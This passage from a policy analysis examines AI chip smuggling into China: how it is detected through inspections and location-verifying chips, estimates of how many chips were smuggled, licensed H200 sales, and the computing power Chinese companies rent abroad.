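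Court dates somewhat overstate how long detection takes, because investigators often know of a scheme long before they reveal it. Agents arrested Hsu in May 2025, while he was still shipping, but the court did not unseal the case until December. BIS had put a hold on Super Micro's deliveries to Company-1 well before the indictment. Prosecutors need proof that will stand up in court, while inspectors checking an inventory could demand to see the chips as soon as they suspected something. However, these cases exclude schemes that nobody has caught.

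The evidence consists mostly of paperwork. The Lui indictment cites bank records and emails, including a message in which an alleged accomplice told a Malaysian official that all 27 servers had gone to China. The case against Megaspeed rests on a mismatch between trade records and the equipment on site. An inventory would make the same kind of comparison for every owner at regular intervals. But a mismatch alone doesn't settle much. A year after the public learned of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, nobody outside the investigation knows where they are.

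### Export officers and site inspections

The Commerce Department sends officers to foreign buyers to check whether goods are at the locations listed in the paperwork. Counting every chip would take them a long time. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips, for example, would fill 17,000 servers, which would take one inspector seven weeks to check at one minute per server.

Random samples make the job much smaller. If a share *m* of the declared servers is missing, the chance that a sample of *n* servers includes at least one missing one is

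P = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Suppose Megaspeed had declared all 136,000 chips as present when 37% of them were gone. An inspector who asked to see ten servers, chosen at random from the list, would have had a 99% chance of finding a gap. Smaller leaks are harder to find. If only 1% were missing, the inspector would have to check about 300 servers for a 95% chance of noticing. For a company of Megaspeed's size, that 1% is 1,360 chips, which could complete four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days even if they were all just H100s.

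More officers would therefore help a good deal, and they would cost little compared with the goods. If we assume an officer costs $500,000 a year with travel and support, a hundred would cost $50 million, or about 1% of what Megaspeed spent on Nvidia hardware. But a shortage of staff does not explain every delay. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), and it acted only after news of a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive caused an outcry in Washington.

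Inspections that do take place can also fail. According to the Super Micro indictment, Sun helped set up dummy servers in December 2025 and lied to the Commerce Department officer who came to inspect them, when the real servers were already in China. An inspector who only counts servers will miss this. The sampling formula works only if the inspector chooses which servers to check and can confirm the identity of the chips inside, preferably using a secret key in each chip that a dummy cannot imitate.

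Audits are also less effective when a company knows the date, because it can borrow servers or move them beforehand. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, rightly objects that the bill allows "periodic" audits without requiring random or short-notice ones.

### Checks on the buyer

Stopping a bad sale is better than looking for the chips afterwards, and in several cases the buyer should have looked suspicious. The US attorney described Hao Global as a shell company with virtually no assets, funded by more than $50 million in transfers linked to China. According to the indictment, Company-1 had nowhere to put most of the servers it bought. Its roughly 80,000 chips would have drawn at least 100 megawatts, based on the H100's power use, and few data centres are that large. A seller who asked to see Company-1's electricity contract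 would have had good reason to stop the sale.

Sellers have little incentive to ask about their buyers. Bessent publicly questioned whether Nvidia had known its client in the Megaspeed case. Epoch AI relays the story of a broker whose $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff came to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still counts all 2,400 chips among those allegedly smuggled.

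The November rule moves part of this check to the government, which now has to approve advanced chips for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries before they leave. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), a server company's sales chief complained that Malaysian customers who had already passed background checks now face another layer of them. Smugglers can still get around the rule by moving to a country that is not on the list or using one of the exempt companies with American headquarters.

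Blacklisting a buyer has narrower effects. McGuire argued that blacklisting Megaspeed would hardly affect its access to Nvidia chips, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the department had left out a provision that extends a listing to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the best chips. The bigger weakness is that the people behind a blacklisted company can set up a new one.

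### Chips that report their location

A chip could also help to show where it is. Satellite positioning works badly inside buildings and is easy to fake, so the usual proposal relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal can travel faster than light, so

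distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that answers a query from a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away and therefore not in China. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. The round trip would take at least 20 milliseconds by fibre, and 13 even by a perfectly straight radio link.

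A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, because nobody can make a signal arrive early. A slow reply doesn't show whether it is near or far, because anyone can delay a signal, and ordinary networks constantly do so through indirect cable routes and equipment that adds waiting time. The method therefore needs trusted servers fairly close to every place where chips are allowed. It is less reliable near a border, because the circle around the server may include both countries.

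The test depends on the chip's secret key as well as the timing, because otherwise any computer in Malaysia could answer for a chip in China. A computer without the key would have to forward the question to the real chip, and the detour would lengthen the delay. Someone who extracted the key from a chip could defeat the test.

A location check also can't show what a chip is computing or for whom. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a company can use chips abroad without importing any. A chip that stops responding may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off or disconnected from the internet for security. Inspectors can still use the lack of a response to identify which chips to ask about first, within days instead of years.

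Nvidia's version is a program called Fleet Intelligence, which the owner installs on the servers. It sends data about the chips to Nvidia and, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), uses signal delays to estimate where they are. Smugglers were unlikely to install it when Nvidia first presented it, because it was voluntary then, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* noted.

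It covers just over 100,000 chips. That is fewer than Megaspeed alone imported and less than 2% of the 5.9 million Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026.

Chips already sold are hard to add because their owners would have to install the program, and Nvidia can do little to an owner who refuses except withhold support and future sales. Older chips also lack some necessary functions. Fleet Intelligence can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation. It runs on the H100 and H200 without that protection, and TecnoAndroid does not list the older A100 among the supported chips. The chips that Lui allegedly shipped therefore could not be reliably checked even if their current owners cooperated. Anyone taking an inventory would have to find them through inspections and by asking the Chinese government for its records.

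### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's change of position

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of tracking for American AI chips sent abroad. By early November 2026 it was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include it in the final version. Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, as Congress has done every year for half a century, and the White House could still press for changes. The package also includes a softer version of the MATCH Act, which would require ASML to get American permission to service restricted machines in China instead of banning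 the service outright.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached a prohibited user, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company statements as alternatives to a location signal, and Rehman reads the bill as letting the department choose just one. If the department chose company statements, the law would add little, since smugglers already sign false ones.

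The version of the bill that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the department a year to impose the requirement. If the bill becomes law in December 2026 with that deadline, Nvidia could export chips without any mechanism until late 2027. The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. It does not seem to cover chips that are already in a data centre abroad and stay there.

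Representative Bill Foster, one of the sponsors and a former chip designer, originally wanted to go further, telling Reuters that unlicensed chips should be unable to start. That would turn a record-keeping tool into a way to block the use of chips. Nvidia responded to ideas of this kind in August 2025 by saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). The argument has some force against a remote off switch, but much less against a chip that only reports its location when queried.

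The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the milder bill too, and in March 2026 called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment on his account.

On 30 November 2026, days before Huang testified in Congress, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence. It also promised to keep checking customers' sites after delivery. The change makes it hard for the industry to keep arguing that tracking is infeasible, but Nvidia has given no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no penalties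 for customers who don't comply. The requirement would apply to a company like Megaspeed, but not to a front company that poses as an ordinary business, like the buyers named in the papers that Lui allegedly falsified.

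## Estimating how many chips have been smuggled

The smuggling cases made public by April 2026 involve about 282,000 H100e, and investigators have surely not found everything. Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, first from chips diverted from lawful supply chains outside China and then from chips resold inside China. The two estimates should roughly agree because a smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold. Through the end of 2025, the median estimate is about 530,000 H100e based on diversion and about 700,000 based on resale. The combined estimate is 660,000.

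Both counts depend on quantities that nobody knows, such as the share of smuggling that has come to light. Epoch AI handles these with Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst chooses a plausible range for each unknown, and a computer picks a random value from every range, calculates the total and repeats this many thousands of times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5% of results. Simulation is better than multiplying all the highest guesses together, because the unknowns are unlikely to all be at the top of their ranges at once. But the interval reflects only the chosen ranges, and more repetitions don't correct a range that is wrong.

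### From known cases to a total

Epoch AI's database lists twelve smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025, ranging from 141,000 H100e for Super Micro to six chips for a college student. It excludes attempts known to have failed. Super Micro accounts for half of the total and Megaspeed for another 40%, so the other ten cases add up to only about 30,000 H100e.

The simulation then makes three adjustments. Some chips may never have reached China, so it counts between half and all of the Super Micro servers, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It assumes that reports of smuggling are about 80% accurate. It also divides the resulting count by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has become public.

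The middle of each range gives a rough version of the result. Three quarters of Super Micro's chips, half of Megaspeed's and all of the others come to about 191,000 H100e. Taking 80% of that leaves 153,000, and the detection rate does the rest:

| Assumed detection rate | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 250,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

The estimated total varies eightfold depending on the assumed detection rate, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. Epoch AI's median of about 25% draws on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It chose a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler also exposes earlier shipments. That reasoning is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on chips.

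Epoch AI also gives two ranges for the detection rate, 10–80% in its main text and 10–60% in a note. The simulation probably used the narrower one, because the note's median of 24.5% matches that range if the detection rate follows a lognormal distribution, the skewed curve that Epoch AI uses for the number of vendors (√(0.10 × 0.60) ≈ 0.245). A range of 10–80% would have a median of 28% and would lower the estimate by about an eighth.

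At a detection rate of 25% and an accuracy of 80%, every H100e in the database adds 3.2 to the total, so single cases can change the estimate a lot. The rough calculation gives 790,000 H100e if all of Megaspeed's missing chips are in China and 430,000 if none are. But finding such a huge scheme is also evidence that investigators detect huge schemes, which should raise the assumed detection rate.

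Investigators probably find large schemes more easily than small ones. If they detect half of what the two largest schemes smuggle and a tenth of what the others smuggle, the total would be about 500,000 H100e, not very different from the earlier estimate. But the smaller schemes would account for almost half of the total instead of a sixth.

### Counting the sellers in China

Selling restricted chips is legal in China, so vendors advertise and talk to journalists. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11.

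Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 vendors, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips each. The middle values, about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips, give 118,000 chips. Because some buyers arrange their own imports, Epoch AI assumes that 82% of smuggled chips are sold through these vendors, which raises the figure to about 144,000.

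This estimate is probably too low, because a few very large vendors pull the average well above the median. If sales per vendor follow a lognormal distribution, the average vendor sells about 2,700 chips and the total for 2024 is about 250,000. Epoch AI's combined estimate for that year, 169,000 chips, lies between these two totals.

The range of sales per vendor is wide because the evidence is thin. Many sellers had dozens of chips a month, while one reported order was for 2,000. Fewer reports covered the number of vendors in 2025, so Epoch AI widened its range for that number to 20 to 200. It also allowed for much larger vendors from April to July, when the US government had blocked sales of Nvidia's H20. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of restricted chips were sold in China in that period, about $400 million of them by one company, Gate of the Era. Epoch AI converts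 the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100e.

### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI gives more weight to the diversion side, which has the lower median, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still 660,000, above the 615,000 midpoint between the two sides, because the simulation averages a random result from each side. Both sides have a long tail of very high results, and one of these is enough to pull the average up.

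Averaging also narrows the interval. The diversion estimate has a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100e, and the resale estimate has one of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined interval, 290,000 to 1.6 million, starts higher than either because the average is very low only when both estimates are very low. This higher starting point would be justified if the errors in the two estimates were independent. However, five of the twelve diversion cases also appear in the resale evidence, and many of the servers the Financial Times saw on sale came from Super Micro. A lower end of about 200,000 would be more cautious.

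Epoch AI considers it "almost certain" that the true total is above 300,000. That is hard to reconcile with its own estimate based on diversion, which has much lower totals well within its interval. The total could be below 300,000 if Megaspeed diverted few chips and investigators have already found most of the smuggling.

### Three estimates with shared inputs

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). Its median is about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. CNAS's simulation includes small orders that shell companies place with resellers, and large orders by real cloud companies that pass on part of what they buy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended the estimate to 2025. The table gives the medians in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion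 for the CNAS figure.

| | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 | 140,000 (from CNAS) | 159,000 |
| 2025 | – | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | – | 452,000 | 660,000 |
| 90% interval | 13,000–599,000 (2024 only) | 194,000–1.3 million | 290,000–1.6 million |

ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips as one H100e. According to Epoch AI, CNAS had assumed that only about two thirds were H100s or H200s and the rest were older A100s, which are about a third as fast. With the lower figure of 103,000 H100e, ChinaTalk's total would be about 415,000.

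Epoch AI's total is higher mainly because Epoch assumes faster chips. It estimates that Blackwells made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025. The number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds from 2024 to 2025, and the average chip became 1.8 times as fast, so smuggled computing power tripled.

The three estimates are close, but they share so many sources that together they provide little more evidence than a single estimate made with slightly different assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS, and Epoch AI took its ranges for vendors and their sales from CNAS too. CNAS cites orders of $120 million and $103 million that are also in Epoch AI's database. For 2025, Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both relied on the Super Micro case and the Financial Times report. ChinaTalk's median for that year was 240,000 before the Super Micro news and rose by 30% afterwards.

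CNAS also has more direct evidence from three Chinese online marketplaces, where its researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips. These listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. The researchers call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may advertise chips they don't have, and several brokers may list the same ones.

A random sample would give a much better estimate than any of these methods. Suppose Nvidia picked 1,000 of its restricted chips at random from its sales records, and inspectors tried to find them. If 3% were missing, the estimated share missing among all restricted chips would be about 2% to 4%. Some missing chips would be broken or lost rather than smuggled, and some owners would refuse inspection. Even so, the result would probably be more precise than a range whose upper end is more than five times its lower end.

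### The gap in Malaysian trade records

Trade records provide a check that doesn't depend on journalists or informants. When goods move between two countries, both customs offices should record them. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz, Epoch AI, September 2026) compares the Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

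Smuggling could produce such a gap because smugglers have reason to lie in Malaysia but much less in China, where the trade is legal. If the missing $3.2 billion bought the same mix of chips as in the Super Micro case at the same prices, it would have bought about 180,000 H100e. At black-market prices, which are one and a half to two times as high, it would have bought 90,000 to 120,000. The full range of 90,000 to 180,000 is 14–27% of Epoch AI's central estimate, which is plausible for one of several routes into China.

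Malaysian customs has caught shipments of this kind. In June 2026 it found 72 servers with advanced AI chips in the free trade zone of Kuala Lumpur's airport. The paperwork described them as "computer components" and listed Malaysia as a transit stop, according to NDTV's *AI Chips Worth $13 Million Seized At Malaysia's Kuala Lumpur Airport*. In October it seized another 30 servers, according to The Straits Times' *AI chips worth $15.5 million seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says*. Officials linked at least five cases, involving chips worth more than 100 million ringgit (about $24 million), to the same syndicate. Their value is about 1.5% of the average yearly gap in 2024 and 2025.

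The gap also has several possible innocent explanations:

- **Routes through other places.** Customs offices usually record imports by where the goods were made and exports by where they are going next. A server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong could therefore count as a Malaysian export to Hong Kong and a Chinese import from Malaysia.
- **Goods in transit.** Countries often leave goods that only pass through a free trade zone out of their export figures. Servers with H20 chips, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until April 2025, could have taken this route.
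- **Different product codes.** One customs heading covers everything from laptops to AI servers, while AI chips on their own count as computer parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia*. If the two countries classified the same shipment differently, it would be missing from one side of the comparison.
- **Freight and timing.** Import values usually include freight and insurance, and goods shipped in December may arrive in January. These differences are far too small to explain a sixfold gap.

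The first three could plausibly explain a large part of the $3.2 billion. To distinguish them from smuggling, investigators would have to match individual shipments, or at least check whether Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong are correspondingly high. The gap is therefore decent evidence of smuggling through Malaysia, but it is a poor measure of the amount.

It also leaves most of the hardware in Malaysia unexplained. Taiwan exported $1.9 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025 alone, more than half of the two-year gap. Malaysian data centres may have kept much of this hardware, and many of them serve Chinese customers who don't need to move the chips.

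Records that name the chips show far less. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025, worth about $13.4 million. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 chips, worth $1.7 million, in the seven months to January 2026. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, since it counted only chips named explicitly in the documents. Its count would miss servers labelled as tea or toys, a method some smugglers have used. The records it found also look unreliable. Some valuable shipments listed no weight or freight cost and had suspiciously round values, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

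### Smuggling in 2026

No comparable estimate covers 2026. If smuggling continued at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2025, the total would reach about 1.1 million H100e by the end of 2026. But Epoch AI thought in April that smuggling might slow because several large operations had been disrupted. Lawful sales of the H200 would also weaken the incentive to smuggle, though Beijing's import restrictions limit that effect.

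The Malaysian seizures show that smuggling had not stopped. On 30 November the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally delivered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips found in a Shanghai data centre to a customer in Malaysia. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that Gigabyte sent the rack as a sample in late 2025, with the required permits and a signed promise not to resell it to restricted destinations.

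New cases also keep adding to the count for earlier years. Greg Lui's alleged shipments, up to about 8,500 H100e in 2023 and 2024, were not in Epoch AI's database in April because he was not arrested until October. ChinaTalk reports that Megaspeed has bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, compared with $4.6 billion in the figures Epoch AI used. Nobody has published how many of the additional chips are missing.

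The November rule on rented computing could increase or reduce smuggling. Chinese companies that lose access to data centres abroad have more reason to smuggle, but the new licence requirements for Malaysia and its neighbours make chips harder to obtain there. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia.

### Whether scattered chips matter

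Nvidia argues that smuggled chips are of little use for large-scale AI. It called building data centres from them "a losing proposition", according to *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Nvidia doesn't service such systems, and a large cluster needs constant repairs. According to ChinaTalk, it is unclear how well other engineers can fix Nvidia's hardware.

The resale evidence gives this argument some support. Many vendors sell dozens or a few hundred chips at a time, and not every buyer is an AI developer. One order of 2,400 H100s was for a maker of electrical appliances. A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 163,000 H100e, more than even the Super Micro servers would provide if all of them had reached China and been installed in one building. So probably no one has trained a model of that size on smuggled chips alone.

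But smuggled chips can help a developer even if it doesn't use them for the final training run. It can use them for experiments or to serve customers, and keep its lawful chips for training. CNAS estimates that smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1–40%. The share was probably higher in 2025, when many of the smuggled chips were Blackwells. An analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, suggests that six leading models from four Chinese developers show signs of having used Blackwells. The analysis does not show whether the developers smuggled those chips or rented them.

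The alleged diversion is also much more concentrated than the retail trade suggests. Super Micro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of it, and a company that diverts tens of thousands of chips can supply whole clusters. Single orders have exceeded 2,000 chips, ChinaTalk's minimum for a cluster that can train the most advanced models. It is unknown how many of the chips stayed together after they reached China.

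Spreading smuggled chips across many small sites would make them more dangerous under a strict compute cap. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. If these were H100s, 300 of them could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in just over three months, at a site far too small for satellites to identify.

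## Counting licensed sales and computing rented abroad

China also obtains American computing power by routes that governments permit, mainly buying licensed chips and renting computing power abroad. Washington approved large sales of Nvidia's H200, but Beijing let few of the chips into the mainland in 2026. Chinese companies were probably renting 700,000 to 1 million H100e in foreign data centres that year, more than Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025.

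### H20 and H200 sales

Until April 2025, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could lawfully buy. Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales for the quarter that ended that month, before a new licence requirement stopped them. At about $12,000 each, that would be 380,000 chips, or about 60,000 H100e, because the H20 does less than a sixth as much arithmetic as an H100. The H20 is more useful for running models than this suggests, since its memory is faster than the H100's.

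Washington agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, but Chinese regulators then banned companies from buying it. McGuire considered the ban "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, also thought this possible in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), and expected the restrictions to be short-lived if Beijing cared about keeping up in AI. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing restricted that too. So bargaining was probably not the only motive, although Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell chips.

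The United States approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, according to Financial Express. Reports of how many chips each could buy range from 75,000 to 100,000, so the ten together might have bought 750,000 to 1 million. Each H200 counts as one H100e because it differs from the H100 only in its memory.

On 14 July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, as Quaggin reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, so reluctance at the top of BIS was probably not the reason so few arrived.

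The first deliveries under Chinese import licences came in August. Beijing decided on licences case by case and required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" means five, about 50,000 chips had entered the mainland.

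The figure of 600,000, which comes from two anonymous sources, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $31,000 each, that is fewer than 80,000 chips, whereas 600,000 would cost almost $19 billion. Most of the 600,000 would have had to reach Hong Kong after Kessler's statement in July. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of them as sold, or the figure is too high.

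American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so whether these chips reach the mainland is mainly up to Beijing. Its restrictions have made H200s scarce there. By the end of October, mainland sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, or over $110,000 per chip. That was three times the price a year earlier, and it leaves plenty of profit for anyone who can get the chips across the border.

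Weaker chips may become a larger legal source of computing power. CNA also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export limits. If each were as fast as an H20, together they would equal about 450,000 H100e. But these are orders rather than deliveries, and Chinese regulators have banned a similar card before.

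### Rare earths and the decision to sell

China, which refines most of the world's rare earths, can retaliate by withholding them. These metals are used in the strong magnets in cars, weapons and industrial machinery. In April 2025 China began to require export licences for several of them, and some foreign carmakers soon ran short of magnets. In July Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the return of the H20 was part of a trade deal covering magnets.

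The link between China's control of rare earths and the H200 sales is weaker. Trump announced the sales after trade talks and a meeting with Xi, but he also had other reasons. Nvidia had lobbied for months, some officials feared that Huawei was becoming a serious competitor, and the US government would collect a 25% tariff on the chips. Rare earths probably made Washington more willing to sell, but they did not get China the Blackwell chip or prevent the November rule on rented computing.

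Both countries are still holding back. They have extended their trade truce until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that new controls on rare earths would destroy the truce, according to NDTV.

This counter-threat matters for any agreement that relies on withholding chips, because it works faster than a refusal to sell them. A car factory uses up its magnets within weeks or months, while Chinese companies can keep using the chips they already have for years. An American threat to stop chip sales is therefore only credible if the United States has large mineral stocks or other suppliers.

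### Whether selling chips keeps China dependent

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive until November 2026, argued for years that the United States should not give up the Chinese market. Kessler defended the H200 decision similarly, saying that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". On this view, Chinese developers who can buy Nvidia chips will keep writing software for them, and Huawei will lose customers and the feedback it needs to improve. China would then still need American chips, so Washington could threaten to cut off supply.

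IFP and McGuire reply that licensed sales would add to Huawei's chips rather than replace them. Huawei's output depends on how much memory it can get, and it already sells everything it makes. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for domestic chips. In July 2026, officials reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese processors for running models. That guidance supports IFP's view, at least on the number of chips. The software argument is stronger, since Beijing allowed the purchases for training, where Chinese developers still rely most on Nvidia.

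IFP estimated what sales would do to the American lead in new compute in 2026. It used B300-equivalents (B300e), which measure chips against Nvidia's B300 instead of the H100. It assumed that American companies would design 6.89 million B300e of chips, that three quarters of those not sold to China would go to the United States, and that China would make 167,000 itself:

- With no sales and no smuggling, the United States would get 31 times as much new compute as China.
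- If smugglers diverted 4% of the American chips, the ratio would fall to about 12.
- If China could buy the B30A, a proposed chip half as fast as the B300, and its share of Nvidia's sales returned to the level before the controls, the ratio would be 4.

The ratio falls so steeply because China's own output is small. A leak of 4% of American production, about 276,000 B300e, is more than IFP expected China to make in the whole year.

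McGuire similarly calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200s in 2026, China would get more compute that year than it could make for itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. Actual deliveries in 2026 were too small to test this. The argument about dependence also has a gap, because a buyer with 3 million stockpiled chips can wait out a cut-off for longer than one with none.

### Testing a forecast for 2026

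The researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire the equivalent of about 320,000 B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of this to come from legally sold H200s, 25% from Huawei chips made in China, and the rest from smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad. He left out rented computing. The table converts his figures to H100 equivalents, at 2.5 per B300.

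| Source | Forecast (H100e) | Outcome (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful H200s | 480,000 | About 50,000 on the mainland by November |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | Up to 880,000, by Epoch AI's estimate |
| Smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad | 120,000 | Unknown |
| Total | 800,000 | About 930,000, plus smuggled chips |

The forecast of the total was good, even if smuggling continued at its 2025 rate of 480,000 H100e a year. That would bring the actual total to about 1.4 million, just below the forecast interval's upper limit of 1.5 million. But the forecast was right about the total only because two large errors cancelled out.

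The assumption about the H200 failed because Beijing kept the chips out despite the American licences. Grunewald was right to expect large approvals and, if the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong exist, roughly right about how many would leave the United States.

Grunewald also expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to limit Huawei more than it did. Huawei put slower memory in about half of its chips and still had foreign memory in stock. Some of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's figure may contain dies from TSMC, which he would have counted as made abroad. Excluding all 910Cs, Huawei's output would still be about 540,000 H100e, well over twice his forecast.

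### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies that cannot import Blackwell chips can rent them abroad. In December 2025 Tencent agreed to rent 15,000 B200s (about 33,000 H100e) from a Japanese cloud provider for $1.2 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Much of the computing capacity planned there will serve Chinese customers under contracts of five to seven years. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through foreign cloud services.

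Carnegie described these arrangements as lawful in May 2026, though BIS now disputes this.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates the computing that Chinese companies rent abroad at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The lower figure adds up the rentals that journalists and companies have reported, so it misses unreported deals. The upper figure is all the computing that Chinese companies could conceivably rent.

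King started the upper estimate with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 to the end of 2025. Removing chips sold to China and to companies that don't rent them out left about 16 million. Removing those reserved for leading American AI developers left 11 million, and further deductions for smaller owners left 9 million. Cloud companies have many other customers, so China can't be renting all of this.

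King thinks the true figure is probably close to 670,000 if the reports are accurate, and cites a ChinaTalk simulation that gave about 1 million. Demand provides another check. ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated that Chinese companies need about 2.8 million H100e to train and run their models. They already had about 1.8 million at home, so they would need to rent another million. Renting 9 million would give them almost four times what they seem to need. Corvino says his method involves a lot of guessing, but it would have to be very wrong for the 9 million figure to be right.

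A few large customers could quickly change the total computing power that Chinese companies rent. SemiAnalysis described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer and expected a cluster they share in Southeast Asia to reach the equivalent of about 250,000 B300s in the summer of 2026. That equals about 625,000 H100s, almost as much as King's lower figure for all Chinese rentals.

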